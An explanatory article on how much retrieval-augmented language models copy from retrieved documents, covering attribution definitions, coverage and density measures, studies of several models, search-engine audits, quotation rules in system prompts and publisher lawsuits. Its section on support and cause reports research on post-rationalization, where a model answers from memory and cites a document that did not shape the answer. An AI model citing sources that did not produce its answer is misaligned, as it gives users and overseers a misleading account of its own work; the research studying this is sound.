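# Verbatim copying from retrieved documents and the evaluation of attribution in language models

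## Copying, rewording and two meanings of attribution

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a language model, a program that writes text by predicting one word or piece of a word at a time. Before the model writes, a search step finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, the text the model takes as input. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis and Perez, 2020) introduced the name for models that draw on both the knowledge stored in their parameters during training and an outside collection of text that the system can search. The paper lists the provenance of a model's statements as one of the open problems.

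Attribution is the task of naming the passage that an answer, or part of an answer, is based on, so that a reader can check it. This can be very easy or very hard, depending on how the answer is worded. A model with documents in its prompt may copy a sentence from them, reword it, merge it with another, or draw a conclusion that no document states. Copied wording is easy to trace to its source, and much of the testing of attribution methods has used answers that contain it.

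### One question from search to citation

*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) treats ordinary text generation as a function, y = f(x), that turns an input x into an output y. In RAG, the input includes both the question and the retrieved passages. For example, one question in *HAGRID* (Kamalloo, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), a collection of questions, passages and cited answers for training and testing such systems, is "What was Octavia E. Butler's first novel?"

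The first step is to retrieve passages, and *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical set-up for this. The researchers cut Wikipedia into chunks of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). A standard word-matching formula then picks 30 chunks for each question, a second model reorders them, and the best five go into the prompt. Kamalloo and colleagues could skip the search because they started from a collection in which people had already marked the relevant Wikipedia passages. The Butler question has two such passages. One is about the novel *Survivor*, which came out in 1978. The other covers the start of Butler's career, with a first published work, "Crossover", in a 1971 anthology and then a series of novels begun in 1974. Its key sentence is "The first novel, 'Patternmaster' (1976), eventually became the last installment",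 followed by a few words that make clear that "last" refers to the order of events in the stories.

The prompt begins with an instruction to answer briefly from the given texts and put references in square brackets, followed by the question, the two numbered passages and the word "ANSWER". OpenAI's GPT-3.5 named *Patternmaster*, gave the year 1976, added that the book was the first installment of the Patternist series, and ended with "[2]". Human annotators marked the answer as informative and attributable to the cited passage. Their judgment was a little generous, since the book is the first installment only in order of publication.

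In this case the model wrote the citation itself as part of the answer. Commercial systems do something similar with additional software. Anthropic explains in *Introducing Citations on the Anthropic API* that its software splits the user's documents into sentences and passes these to the model with the question. According to Anthropic's documentation, the answer comes back in blocks, and a block can contain a claim and a list of the places that support it. Other systems write the whole answer first and then run a second search for passages that agree with it. Wallat and colleagues point out that such a citation cannot reflect how the model arrived at its answer.

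### Five ways to word an answer

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) distinguishes five forms an answer can take when only its wording changes and the source passage stays the same. It defines each form by the logical relation between a sentence of the answer, u, and the set of source quotes that the sentence cites, Q. Q ⇔ u means that u and Q carry the same information, while Q ⇒ u means that u follows from Q but may carry less. The sample answers to the Butler question in the table are invented, with the words about *Patternmaster* as the source quote.

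| Form | Sample answer | Relation to the cited quotes |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | The first novel, "Patternmaster" (1976), eventually became the last installment | u = q: the sentence is the quote |
| Quoted | "The first novel" was "'Patternmaster' (1976)", which "eventually became the last installment". | Q ⇔ u, and every quote stands in u word for word, in quotation marks |
| Paraphrased | *Patternmaster*, from 1976, was the earliest of the novels but ended up as the final part. | Q ⇔ u |
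| Entailed | Butler's first novel was *Patternmaster*. | Q ⇒ u |
| Abstractive | Butler, who was born in California, wrote *Patternmaster* as a first novel. | Q ⇒ the cited claims in u; u may contain others |

The quoted form has the same logic as a paraphrase but keeps the source's wording, so a reader checking it only has to confirm that the quote means what it meant in its original context. A paraphrase changes the words but keeps all the content, including the detail about the last installment, which was not part of the question.

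Entailed answers can leave out source content and add reasoning. One test question in the study asks whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, come from the same country. The sources identify one director as Argentine and the other as British. The quoted and paraphrased answers state these facts in four sentences but don't answer the question. The entailed answer opens with "No", a conclusion that none of the quotes contains. This helps explain why human raters found the more reworded answers more useful, though also slower to check.

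The fifth form goes beyond the sources, because nothing in the cited quote supports the remark about California. Elsewhere, "abstractive" usually has a wider meaning. *The Extractive-Abstractive Axis* (Teneva, 2023) contrasts search engines, which return passages of existing text, with language models, which synthesise several documents into new text. The wider meaning is the useful one for questions about copying. In this sense, an abstractive answer rewords, condenses or combines its sources, or draws conclusions from them, whether or not it also adds information they don't contain.

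Language models often write something between the two. Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues (2024) observed in *Peering into the Mind of Language Models* that answers to questions about a supplied document tend to consist of factual spans (continuous stretches of words) copied word for word, joined by "glue text" that the model writes itself. Such answers are semi-extractive. They look much like the quoted form without the quotation marks, so a reader cannot see where the copying starts and stops.

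### Coverage and density

The two most useful measures of how much of an answer is copied come from work on news summaries. In *Newsroom*, Grusky, Naaman and Artzi (2018) first identify the fragments that a summary shares with its source. Their procedure starts at the first word of the summary and searches the source for the longest run of words that matches from that point. If it finds a match, it records the run as a shared fragment and moves to the word after it. Otherwise, it counts the current word as new and moves to the next one. The same procedure works for an answer and its retrieved passages.

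Let |S| be the number of words in the answer and |f| the number of words in a shared fragment f. The sums run over all the shared fragments:

coverage = (1 / |S|) × Σ |f|

density = (1 / |S|) × Σ |f|²

Coverage is the share of the answer's words that lie in some shared fragment. Density is the average length of the fragment each word belongs to, with words outside any shared fragment counted as zero. The formula squares each fragment's length because every word in the fragment contributes that length to the sum. A six-word fragment, for example, adds 6 × 6 = 36.

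A ten-word answer that shares one six-word fragment and two single words with its source has a coverage of (6 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 0.8 and a density of (36 + 1 + 1) / 10 = 3.8. A ten-word answer that shares eight scattered words with the source has the same coverage, but its density is 8 / 10 = 0.8. The first answer has a higher density because it contains a copied phrase, while the second only uses the same vocabulary. Density has no fixed maximum, because an answer copied whole as one fragment has a density equal to its length in words. The densities of short and long answers are therefore not directly comparable.

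An answer can therefore have high coverage without being copied verbatim, as the Butler question shows. The entailed answer, "Butler's first novel was *Patternmaster*", has a coverage of 1.0 against the second passage as HAGRID prints it, ignoring punctuation, because all five words occur there. But the longest shared fragment is "Butler's first", which comes from the sentence about "Crossover", and density is (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 5 = 1.4. The wrong answer "Butler's first novel was 'Crossover'" also has a coverage of 1.0, and its density is higher, at 1.8, because "was 'Crossover'" is a fragment too. Grusky and colleagues had warned that words from an article, put in a new order, can convey ideas that the article does not contain.

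Some overlap also occurs simply because two texts have the same subject. In *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) found that on average 61% of the words in 50 human-written reference summaries from XSUM, a dataset known for its free rewording, also occurred in the source article. The figure was 83% for 50 summaries from CNN/DailyMail, whose style is much closer to extraction. Names, dates and words like "the" account for much of the overlap between any two texts about one event, so a count of single shared words will be high even without copying.

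### The test for support

Neither measure shows whether a passage supports an answer, because that depends on meaning. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) set out the usual test for this in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement s attributable to identified sources (AIS) if the system supplies some part P of a body of text and an ordinary reader would agree, with the degree of confidence the testers require, that "According to P, s".

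The statement has to make sense by itself before anyone can apply the test. In their main example, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album and then how old Harrison was when it was released, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". Annotators have to judge what this means in the context of the conversation, which is that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source is a short biographical paragraph that includes his date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the album's release date, November 1968. A reader who subtracts the first date from the second will agree that, according to the paragraph, Harrison was 25. The answer therefore passes, although his age doesn't appear in the paragraph and the only "25" there is the day of the month he was born.

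The requirement about confidence leaves room for judgement about how much inference to allow. Another of their examples adds the running times of three *Lord of the Rings* films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, to get 558 minutes for the trilogy. The sum is simple, but the reader has to know which films make up the trilogy. The Butler answer requires a smaller inference of the same kind. In the passage, *Patternmaster* is the first novel of a series, so a strict reader could object that it is not necessarily Butler's first novel.

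AIS tests whether a source supports a statement, not whether the statement is true. If the paragraph had given the wrong birth year for Harrison, a wrong age based on it would have passed. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of sources to other measures and assume that system builders will choose trustworthy ones. They also relied on trained human annotators, which is slow. AutoAIS, an automatic version, uses a model to make the judgement instead.

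### Support and cause

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) names two different relations that two groups of researchers had been calling "attribution". Corroborative attribution identifies a source that supports a statement, while contributive attribution identifies a source that caused the model to write it. A passage can support a statement without having influenced the model.

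Standards for corroboration vary in strictness. Under exact match, a source corroborates an answer if it contains the answer word for word. Looser standards accept an answer that is a valid paraphrase of the source or follows logically from it, which is close to the AIS standard. None of these standards depends on the model, so the same passages would support the same sentence if a different model or a person had written it.

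Contribution does depend on the model, because it is measured against what that model would have done otherwise. The main definition in the 2023 paper is based on how the output would differ if the model had never trained on a given text. An appendix suggests applying the same test to text in the prompt. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a method that leaves out parts of the prompt and records how far the probability of the original statement falls.

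Wallat and colleagues describe a simple case in which the two meanings of attribution give different results. Someone asks for the capital of Germany, and one of the retrieved documents contains the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". The model learned this fact in training and would have answered "Berlin" without the documents. It answers from memory, finds a document that agrees, and cites it. The citation is correct as corroborative attribution because the document supports the answer, but false as contributive attribution because the document did not affect it. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalization, and the resulting citation looks exactly like one to a document that the model did use. They call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

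The opposite case arises when a model misreads its sources. Suppose the sentence about Butler's first published work leads a model to answer that Butler's first novel was "Crossover". No passage supports the answer, so a corroborative method should return nothing. A contributive method should return the sentence about "Crossover", which would help a person explain the mistake. Cohen-Wang and colleagues make this argument for contributive attribution, and add that when a model answers from memory, a contributive method should point to no part of the prompt.

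Wallat and colleagues also tested how readily a model cites a document merely because it contains the wording of an answer. They used Command-R+, which Cohere trained to give cited answers, and real questions that people had typed into Google. From the model's answers they took short cited statements, on average two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and added them to the end of other documents without any surrounding facts. Then they had the model answer again. It cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random, 57% when the model had earlier predicted it to be relevant but had not cited it, and 55% when the model had cited it for other information.

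Wallat and colleagues take these results as a sign that post-rationalization is common. The results are good evidence that this model's citations often follow matching words, but weaker evidence about where the answers came from, because a model could take a fact from one document in its prompt and cite another that happens to contain the same two words. They also note that they assume the extra text does not change how the model reaches the answer, and that only examining its internal states could confirm this.

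When an answer copies a long span, the passage that supports it is usually also the passage that caused it. If an answer shares twelve consecutive words with one retrieved passage and no other, that passage supports those words by the strictest standard and very probably caused them, unless the model had memorised the same text in training. A program can find the passage by searching for the string, without understanding the question, the answer or the model. Phukan and colleagues define attribution as tracing copied tokens back to their place in the document, and they report that many of their test examples have an unambiguous exact match. In the harder examples, the same string occurs in several places and only the context can distinguish them. They acknowledge that their datasets label only verbatim spans. On such a test, a method that follows meaning and a method that compares strings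 can get the same high score. The answer about George Harrison's age would distinguish the two methods, because a string search for "25" finds a birthday.

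## How much of an answer is copied: counts of shared words

### Shared vocabulary in GPT-3.5's answers

HAGRID, the collection that contains the Octavia Butler question, includes an early count of copying. Kamalloo and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 4,532 answers to 2,638 questions, with an average of nearly three relevant Wikipedia passages per question. They computed each answer's coverage and density against the passages it cited. Coverage was mostly between 0.5 and 1.0, while density varied more. They concluded that the answers are mostly extractive.

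At least half of the words in GPT-3.5's answers usually also appeared in its sources, but coverage this high doesn't by itself establish copying. The XSUM summaries, which people worded freely, had an average coverage of 61%.

The spread in density suggests that only some answers contained long copied passages, though differences in answer length may explain part of the spread. The number of answers with such passages is unknown.

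A year later, Phukan and colleagues more specifically described answers as copied factual spans joined by glue text. This observation motivated their attribution method, and they illustrated it with an example. They also cited *Inference with Reference* (Yang, Ge and colleagues, 2023), which had reported the same overlap and used it to make models generate text faster. Neither group counted how many answers take this form, or how much of a typical answer is glue text.

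### Support is a different quantity

A model can stay close to its documents in content without repeating their wording. *Understanding Retrieval Augmentation for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured closeness of content in answers to 100 questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". It compared three models that had the same documents, three or four snippets of about 100 words each. WebGPT is an OpenAI model trained to search the web and write answers from what it finds. GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, a much smaller open model, had no such training. Three annotators labelled each sentence of each answer as supported, partly supported or not supported by the snippets, and the majority label counted. The resulting dataset is called SALAD.

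| Model | Documents in the prompt | Supported | Partly supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Found by WebGPT | 95% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Found by WebGPT | 85% | 4% | 11% |
| Alpaca | Found by WebGPT | 61% | 7% | 32% |
| GPT-3.5 | Found by people | 73% | 7% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 22% | 8% | 70% |
| Alpaca | None | 23% | 6% | 71% |

The first three rows show how much the model matters when the documents stay the same. They are weak evidence about copying, because the annotators judged meaning and gave a faithful paraphrase the same label as a quotation. In the last two rows, the models had no documents, and the annotators checked their answers against the snippets that WebGPT had found. More than a fifth of the sentences still passed. The models had no snippets to copy, so they must have drawn those sentences from what they had learned in training.

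HAGRID also shows that an answer's similarity to its sources is only loosely connected to whether those sources support it. Kamalloo and colleagues used a standard automatic score to measure how similar each answer sentence was to the sentences it cited. The median score for answers that annotators had marked as attributable differed only slightly from the median for the rest.

The SALAD study contains one indirect sign of copying. Chen and colleagues measured the perplexity of the answers, which is how unexpected the text is to another language model, in this case GPT-2 XL. GPT-3.5's answers had an average perplexity of 6.1 without documents, 6.8 with documents about an unrelated question and 11.6 with the documents that WebGPT had found. Chen and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have copied rare words from the relevant documents. But relevant documents also add unfamiliar facts, which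 would make an answer less predictable even in the model's own words.

In *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025), Tao, Hiatt and colleagues report a more recent figure for content. They gave models background text in English, Spanish or Danish and measured how much of each answer's content came from that text rather than from the model's own knowledge. Only around 50 to 76 percent of the output was grounded in the supplied text, even when that text agreed with what the model already knew. This figure also measures grounding, but it roughly limits how much could have been copied, because a sentence whose content isn't in the supplied text can contain no more than stray phrases from it.

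### A near-zero score on a 2026 model

The lowest counts of shared wording come from Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *LMLineage*, a system built at Lenovo for tracing what an AI agent writes back to what it has read. Their main test set has ten everyday questions in Chinese, each with three real web pages, and 71 sentences of answers from Qwen3.6-35B, an open model. The average similarity in surface wording between these sentences and their sources was about 0.05 on one measure and 0.03 on another. Hou and colleagues take this as evidence that models paraphrase heavily and that word matching fails to trace their answers.

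Whether the scores support that depends on which texts went into the comparison. The first measure is normalised Levenshtein similarity. The Levenshtein distance d between two texts is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. In its usual form, the similarity of a sentence s and a source text t is

similarity = 1 − d(s, t) / max(|s|, |t|)

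where |s| and |t| are the lengths in characters. If the source is longer than the sentence, turning one into the other takes at least |t| − |s| insertions, so the similarity can never be higher than |s| / |t|. A 40-character sentence copied exactly from a page of 4,000 characters would score 0.01. Against a 40-character window that contained the same words, it would score 1.

Elsewhere in their work, Hou and colleagues search each document for the window that best matches an answer sentence, usually one of about the same length, and show that this works better than comparing the sentence with the whole document. But they don't specify which comparison the surface scores use. Their web pages typically have between 1,000 and 6,000 sentences, so a copied sentence of ordinary length could score only about 0.001 against a whole page. An average of 0.05 is too high for whole-page comparisons alone,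 which suggests that at least some of the comparisons used shorter texts. Those could have been windows or the users' questions, which the system also treats as sources.

If the scores do come from windows, they are very low. In a separate test, when Hou and colleagues replaced 75% of the words in a text at random, its surface similarity to the original was still 0.26. The sentences from Qwen3.6-35B scored far below that.

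A low score could also mean that the search found the wrong window. The program matches each sentence to the window closest in meaning, and the average similarity was only 0.21, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the 71 sentences had no web source, because they restated the user's request or came from the model's own knowledge. The result is consistent with a model that rewords nearly everything, but it is too uncertain to estimate how much Qwen3.6-35B copies.

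Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the same two measures as HAGRID in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*. They gave Llama-3-8B, a small open model, a standard prompt for answering from supplied text and had it reason step by step. The median answer was 199 tokens long, with a coverage of 0.55 and a density of 2.7.

Density counts every unshared word as zero, so dividing it by coverage gives the average fragment length for the shared words alone. Here that is 2.7 / 0.55, or about 4.9 tokens, which is approximate because the two medians may come from different answers. A run of five tokens might be a name with a date, a technical term or a stock phrase, while a copied sentence would usually be several times longer. The typical answer from this model therefore shared many short phrases with its source but cannot have consisted mostly of copied sentences. Density varied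 widely, however, with a standard deviation of 2.85, so some answers contained longer copied passages.

### What faster decoding reveals

Engineers have measured the overlap between documents and answers for a different reason. A language model normally writes one token per step, and each step takes a full pass through the model. Yang and colleagues, at Microsoft, found a way to save steps when the answer repeats its documents:

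1. After each step, a program checks whether the last few tokens of the answer also occur in one of the documents.
2. If they do, the program assumes that the answer will go on as the document does, and copies the next several tokens from the document as a guess.
3. The model checks all the guessed tokens in a single pass, by computing which token it would have written at each position.
4. The program keeps the guesses up to the first one that differs from the model's own choice, and puts the model's choice in its place.

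In one example, an answer about insulin has reached the words "from the", which also occur in a retrieved document. The program copies the words that follow in the document, "pancreases cows or pigs. Pork". The model would have written the same text up to the full stop and then "Until", so the program drops "Pork" and the answer grows by six tokens in one step. The finished text is the same as it would have been without copying, and generation is faster only where the answer continues in the same words as a document.

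To test their method on retrieval, Yang and colleagues took real search queries, retrieved ten passages for each and had davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, write the answers. They then timed three sizes of LLaMA model while forcing them through the decoding steps needed to produce those answers. The method was 2.2 to 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding on 100 test answers, which averaged 122 tokens.

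The speed-up can be turned into a minimum for the overlap. Suppose an answer has N tokens and the model needs m steps to write it. Each step produces one token by the ordinary route, so the other N − m tokens must be accepted guesses. A step that also checks guesses takes at least as long as an ordinary step, so a speed-up of S means that m is at most N / S. This gives

share of accepted guesses ≥ 1 − 1/S

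For S = 2.5, at least 60% of the tokens in davinci-003's answers could have been filled in by copying the next token from a document. This is a stricter test than coverage, because a guess counts only if the token before it also matches. It still doesn't prove that the answers contain long quotations. The best setting started a guess after a single matching token, and since a token can be a piece of a word, a run of two might be just one long name.

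The other half of the experiment shows why a high share of accepted guesses does not prove copying. Here davinci-003 answered questions without any documents, and the program took its guesses from davinci-003's answers to similar questions. The model did not see those earlier answers as it wrote, so it could not have copied from them. Yet the method was about 2.2 times as fast as ordinary decoding for the two smaller LLaMA models and 3.1 times as fast for the largest. Compared with the results for retrieved documents, the speedup was slightly smaller for the two smaller models and larger for the largest. A model that answers two similar questions uses many of the same phrases both times. Some of the overlap between an answer and a retrieved web page could likewise come from common ways of writing about a subject.

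*Speculative Decoding* (2026) links the gain in speed to overlap more directly. It compares several methods of guessing ahead, including one that looks up short runs of words in the text so far. The lookup method did best on code editing, where a user supplies a program and asks for a change, and much of the output repeats the input. Its speed-up there was up to 53% higher than that of EAGLE and EAGLE-3, which use an additional trained model to guess. The paper also sorts the requests into five groups by how many short word sequences the output shared with the prompt, and confirms that the lookup method benefits from such repetition.

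These speed-ups are a less reliable measure of copying from documents, because the program can also take its guesses from what the model has already written, so an answer that repeats itself would speed up too. They are still useful for ranking tasks by how much copying they involve. Code editing ranks near the top because most of a correct output is already in the prompt, whereas an answer to a question has to leave out most of its source.

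### Answer length and the choice of measure

Some of the apparent differences between models come from how long their answers are. Rosenthal, Sil and colleagues (2024), in *CLAPNQ*, tested several models on questions that each had one relevant Wikipedia passage. They measured copying with Rouge-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the answer has A words and the passage has P words, the score is

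F = 2L / (A + P)

The formula has the passage length in its denominator, so a short answer gets a low score even if every word of it comes from the passage. The share of the answer that lies in the common sequence is L / A, and rearranging the formula gives L / A = F × (A + P) / (2A). The last column of the table shows this share, calculated from the published averages with a passage length of 912 characters and with character counts in place of word counts.

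| Model | Rouge-L against the passage | Average answer length in characters | Estimated share of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Large, no extra training | 7.1 | 33 | about 100% |
| GPT-4 | 30.0 | 759 | 33% |
| GPT-3.5 | 30.0 | 444 | 46% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 29.0 | 384 | 49% |
| Llama-13B-chat | 34.0 | 491 | 49% |
| FLAN-T5-Large, trained on CLAPNQ | 51.0 | 318 | 99% |

The estimates are rough, since an average of ratios is not the ratio of the averages. For the human-written answers in the dataset, the same calculation gives 86%, while Rosenthal and colleagues measured 94%. Even so, the correction changes how the models compare. FLAN-T5-Large without extra training has the lowest raw score, but its answers are only a few words long and consist almost entirely of words from the passage. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 have the same raw score, but GPT-4 wrote much longer answers, so it probably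 took a smaller share of them from the passage. Because the sequence may have gaps, these shares don't show how long the copied stretches were.

The gap between Llama and GPT-3.5 shrinks in the same way. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which describes a tool for comparing RAG systems, uses CLAPNQ as a test case and lists Llama as significantly more extractive than GPT-3.5. In the averages above, Llama is four points higher on the raw score but only about three percentage points higher in the estimated share, because its longer answers explain part of the raw difference.

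The human-written answers score so high because Rosenthal and colleagues told their annotators to tick the relevant sentences and then copy and paste the relevant text into the answer box. FLAN-T5-Large also learned to copy, after training on fewer than 2,000 of these answers and a similar number of questions that the passage could not answer. How much a model copies can thus depend more on its training data than on its size.

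Differences in answer length also make coverage and density harder to interpret. Long and colleagues compared several systems, including a version of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had trained to rely more on supplied text. Its median answer was only four tokens long, with a coverage of 1.0 and a density of 3.0. That density is close to that of the ordinary model's 199-token answers, although the two kinds of answer are very different.

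### Questions, models and reasoning

The type of question also affects how much a model copies. When Long and colleagues compared three datasets, copying was highest on FaithEval, where the supplied text contradicts well-known facts, lower on PubMedQA's biomedical questions, and lowest on RAGTruth's open-ended everyday questions. Their explanation is that a model can't fall back on its own knowledge when the text contradicts it, that medical terms are hard to reword without losing precision, and that everyday questions often call for a summary of several points. They didn't test these reasons separately, and the datasets differ in other ways, such as text length. The comparison also includes answers written under instructions to copy.

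Most recent model-by-model counts come from summarisation, where the task is to shorten one text, not to answer a question. They are so a weaker guide to RAG, but they include newer models. *Not too long do read* (2025) compares very short summaries of scientific abstracts by the share of their word sequences that do not occur in the abstract. Human researchers used more new wording than any model. Among the models, Llama 4 and gpt-oss reworded most, while Gemma 3 and DeepSeek-R1 stayed closer to the source.

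The order is different for news articles from CNN/DailyMail. *SCURank* (2026) reports coverage and density for small summarisers trained on the output of large models. The small models copied more than both the large models and people, but they copied less when trained on summaries from several large models instead of a single source. In 2023, Yang and colleagues chose a strong model for their test because weak ones tended either to ignore the documents or to repeat them unchanged. A newer or larger model may well reword more, but there is no single trend across all these counts.

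Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, copy more in some tasks than in others. *Reasoning or Not?* (2025) compared summaries of everyday conversations and found that reasoning models had lower coverage and used more new words than models without this step. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, was among the models that copied more from scientific abstracts. The kind of text may explain some of this difference. A summary of a conversation has to turn "I'll be late" into a statement about a person, while a sentence from an abstract can go into a summary almost unchanged.

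The effect of the prompt also varies. Kamalloo and colleagues tried several instructions meant to produce short or long answers from GPT-3.5 and found no significant differences between the results. In experiments by Tao and colleagues, however, asking models to reason step by step led them to write shorter answers and use less of the supplied text. Models built for reasoning also used less of the text than ordinary models that were not asked to reason step by step. Both the prompted models and the reasoning models tended to overlook information late in the text.

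## Copying in search and chat products

In the experiments above, researchers chose the documents and could compare them with the answers. With a commercial search engine or chatbot, outsiders usually see only the question, the answer and a few links. They don't know which passages the search step put in the prompt, or what instructions the company added. The evidence about these products is therefore less complete, and some of it comes from lawyers.

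### The 2023 audit of four search engines

The best-known audit, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), is now mainly of historical interest. It examined answers to 1,450 questions, collected in February and March 2023 from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat. All four answered in full sentences with numbered links. The questions included old Google searches, new posts from "Explain Like I'm Five" and essay questions from the entrance exam for All Souls College, Oxford.

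Human annotators applied the AIS test to each sentence and its links. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, a share that Liu and colleagues call citation recall. Citation precision, the share of citations that supported their sentence, was 74.5%.

The audit also measured how similar the answers were to the cited pages. Whenever a citation gave full or partial support, the annotator copied the smallest set of sentences from the page that justified this judgment. Liu and colleagues then compared the answer sentence with the copied text using two standard scores, BLEU and BERTScore. BLEU is based on shared sequences of up to four words. BERTScore compares words by how a language model represents them, so it also gives credit for close paraphrases.

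| Engine | BLEU | BERTScore | Citation precision | Citation recall | Perceived usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 44.1 | 78.8 | 89.5% | 58.7% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 30.0 | 72.9 | 72.0% | 67.6% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 22.3 | 69.2 | 72.7% | 68.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 28.6 | 72.0 | 63.6% | 11.1% | 4.62 |

Engines that stayed closer to their sources had more accurate citations, with a correlation of 0.80 for both scores. Annotators found engines with more accurate citations less useful, with a correlation of −0.96. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains both results. A copied sentence is almost always supported by the page it came from, but it may not answer the question. In one example, the question was whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society. Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from the pages it cited, so its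 citations were accurate but its answer was of little use.

The explanation is plausible, but each correlation rests on only four data points. Without Bing Chat, the correlation between BLEU and citation precision is about −0.4, so the positive relationship depends entirely on one product. The differences in usefulness are also small, less than 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Comparing copied and reworded sentences from the same engine would be a better test.

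The closeness scores also leave out every sentence whose citations gave no support, which excludes most of YouChat's output. The scores therefore can't be used to calculate what share of an answer an engine copied.

The choice of questions also affects how much copying an audit finds. Liu and colleagues first tried using the titles of articles from WikiHow, a site of practical instructions, as questions, but the engines largely paraphrased or copied the WikiHow article. So they had a language model turn each title into keywords, such as "cut avocado" for "How to Cut An Avocado". Keeping the titles would probably have led them to find more copying in the same four products. Liu and colleagues released their annotations, which other researchers later used to build a test set for attribution methods.

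### Instructions that limit quotation

A company can reduce copying by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the main system prompt for its Claude apps. The version of 1 September 2026, in *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), includes a rule against copying lyrics, poetry or "passages from books and articles", even in part. Claude should offer to describe or analyse the work instead, and keep declining if the user asks again for a smaller piece. The rule doesn't set a word limit.

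The software developer Simon Willison, who tracks changes to these prompts, found that the rule was new in this version (*Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic added it within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company over training on song lyrics, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. The rule seems aimed mainly at requests for a particular text. It is less clear how it applies to an ordinary question, where the model might copy a sentence from a news article found in its search.

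Instructions for that situation may exist in a part of the prompt that Anthropic doesn't publish. When Willison questioned Fable 5.1 about its prompt, the model described separate blocks for web search and citations that the system adds when those features are on. A model's description of its own prompt is weak evidence, but Willison had already noted that the published prompts leave out the tool descriptions.

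Analytics Vidhya's *Inside the Claude Fable 5 System Prompt*, a secondary source, reports a rule for the earlier Fable 5 that limits quotations to fewer than 15 words per source and forbids full paragraphs. Its account probably comes from a leaked copy of the longer prompt, so it is less reliable than Anthropic's own publication.

Coverage and density show what such a limit would change. If no shared fragment is longer than 14 words, each fragment adds at most 14 × |f| to the sum in the density formula, so

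density ≤ 14 × coverage

Under a 15-word limit on quotations, a 200-word answer could quote 14 words from each of five sources and share nothing else with them. Its coverage would be 70 / 200 = 0.35 and its density 5 × 14² / 200 = 4.9, which is higher than the median density of 2.7 that Long and colleagues measured for Llama-3-8B without such a limit (they counted tokens, so the comparison is approximate). The limit would therefore rule out copied paragraphs and most copied sentences but still allow many copied phrases. Measured copying would fall sharply if an evaluator searched for long matching strings, but it might hardly change if the evaluator counted shared words.

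The published prompt applies to claude.ai and the mobile apps. Developers who build their own products on the same model write their own instructions. Two evaluators testing Fable 5.1 could therefore find different amounts of copying if one used the app and the other used the developer interface.

### Citations that include the source passage

Citation features can show readers more source text, even if the model's own sentences contain little of it. According to Anthropic's *Citations*, the documentation for the feature introduced earlier, developers receive the exact passages that support each claim. Without the feature, a developer could ask the model to quote its sources directly, which would put the copied words in the model's output.

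With Anthropic's citation feature, the model writes citations in a standard format, and software converts each one into the cited text and its position in the document. Anthropic doesn't bill developers for the cited text as output, which suggests that the software inserts the passage and the model doesn't have to write it out.

An evaluator therefore has to decide whether source text attached by the software counts as part of the answer. For example, a model might write 100 words that share four five-word phrases with the source, and the software might then attach four 25-word sentences from that source.

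| Text that the evaluator counts | Words | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's sentences | 100 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| The model's sentences and the attached passages | 200 | 0.6 | 13.0 |

If the product displays the passages, the second count is correct for what appears on the screen, but it is very little evidence of how the model writes. It would also make attribution look easy, because a string search will always find the attached sentences in the document, whether or not they support what the model wrote.

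According to Anthropic, its citation feature can cite only documents and locations within the supplied sources, and in the company's own tests it had higher recall and precision than prompting a model to cite. The restriction prevents invented sources, but the model could still cite a real passage that doesn't support its claim.

Anthropic has also described the passages in two ways. In its documentation, it describes them as passages that support a claim, which is corroborative attribution. In its launch announcement, it described them as the sentences that Claude "uses to generate responses", which is contributive attribution. An exact quotation proves only that the passage is in the document, not that it supports the claim or that Claude used it to generate the response.

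### Court cases over copied answers

Publishers have sued several AI companies over answers built from their articles. One defendant is Cohere, which made the Command-R+ model that Wallat and colleagues tested. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Advance Local Media LLC v. Cohere Inc* (2025) summarises the allegations. The publishers say that with retrieval on, Cohere's Command models returned verbatim copies and long excerpts of news articles, as well as summaries that could replace them. They say that with retrieval off, a user who asked for a specific article would often get an invented one under the publisher's name. If this is accurate, the models took the copied text from the retrieved pages, not from memory.

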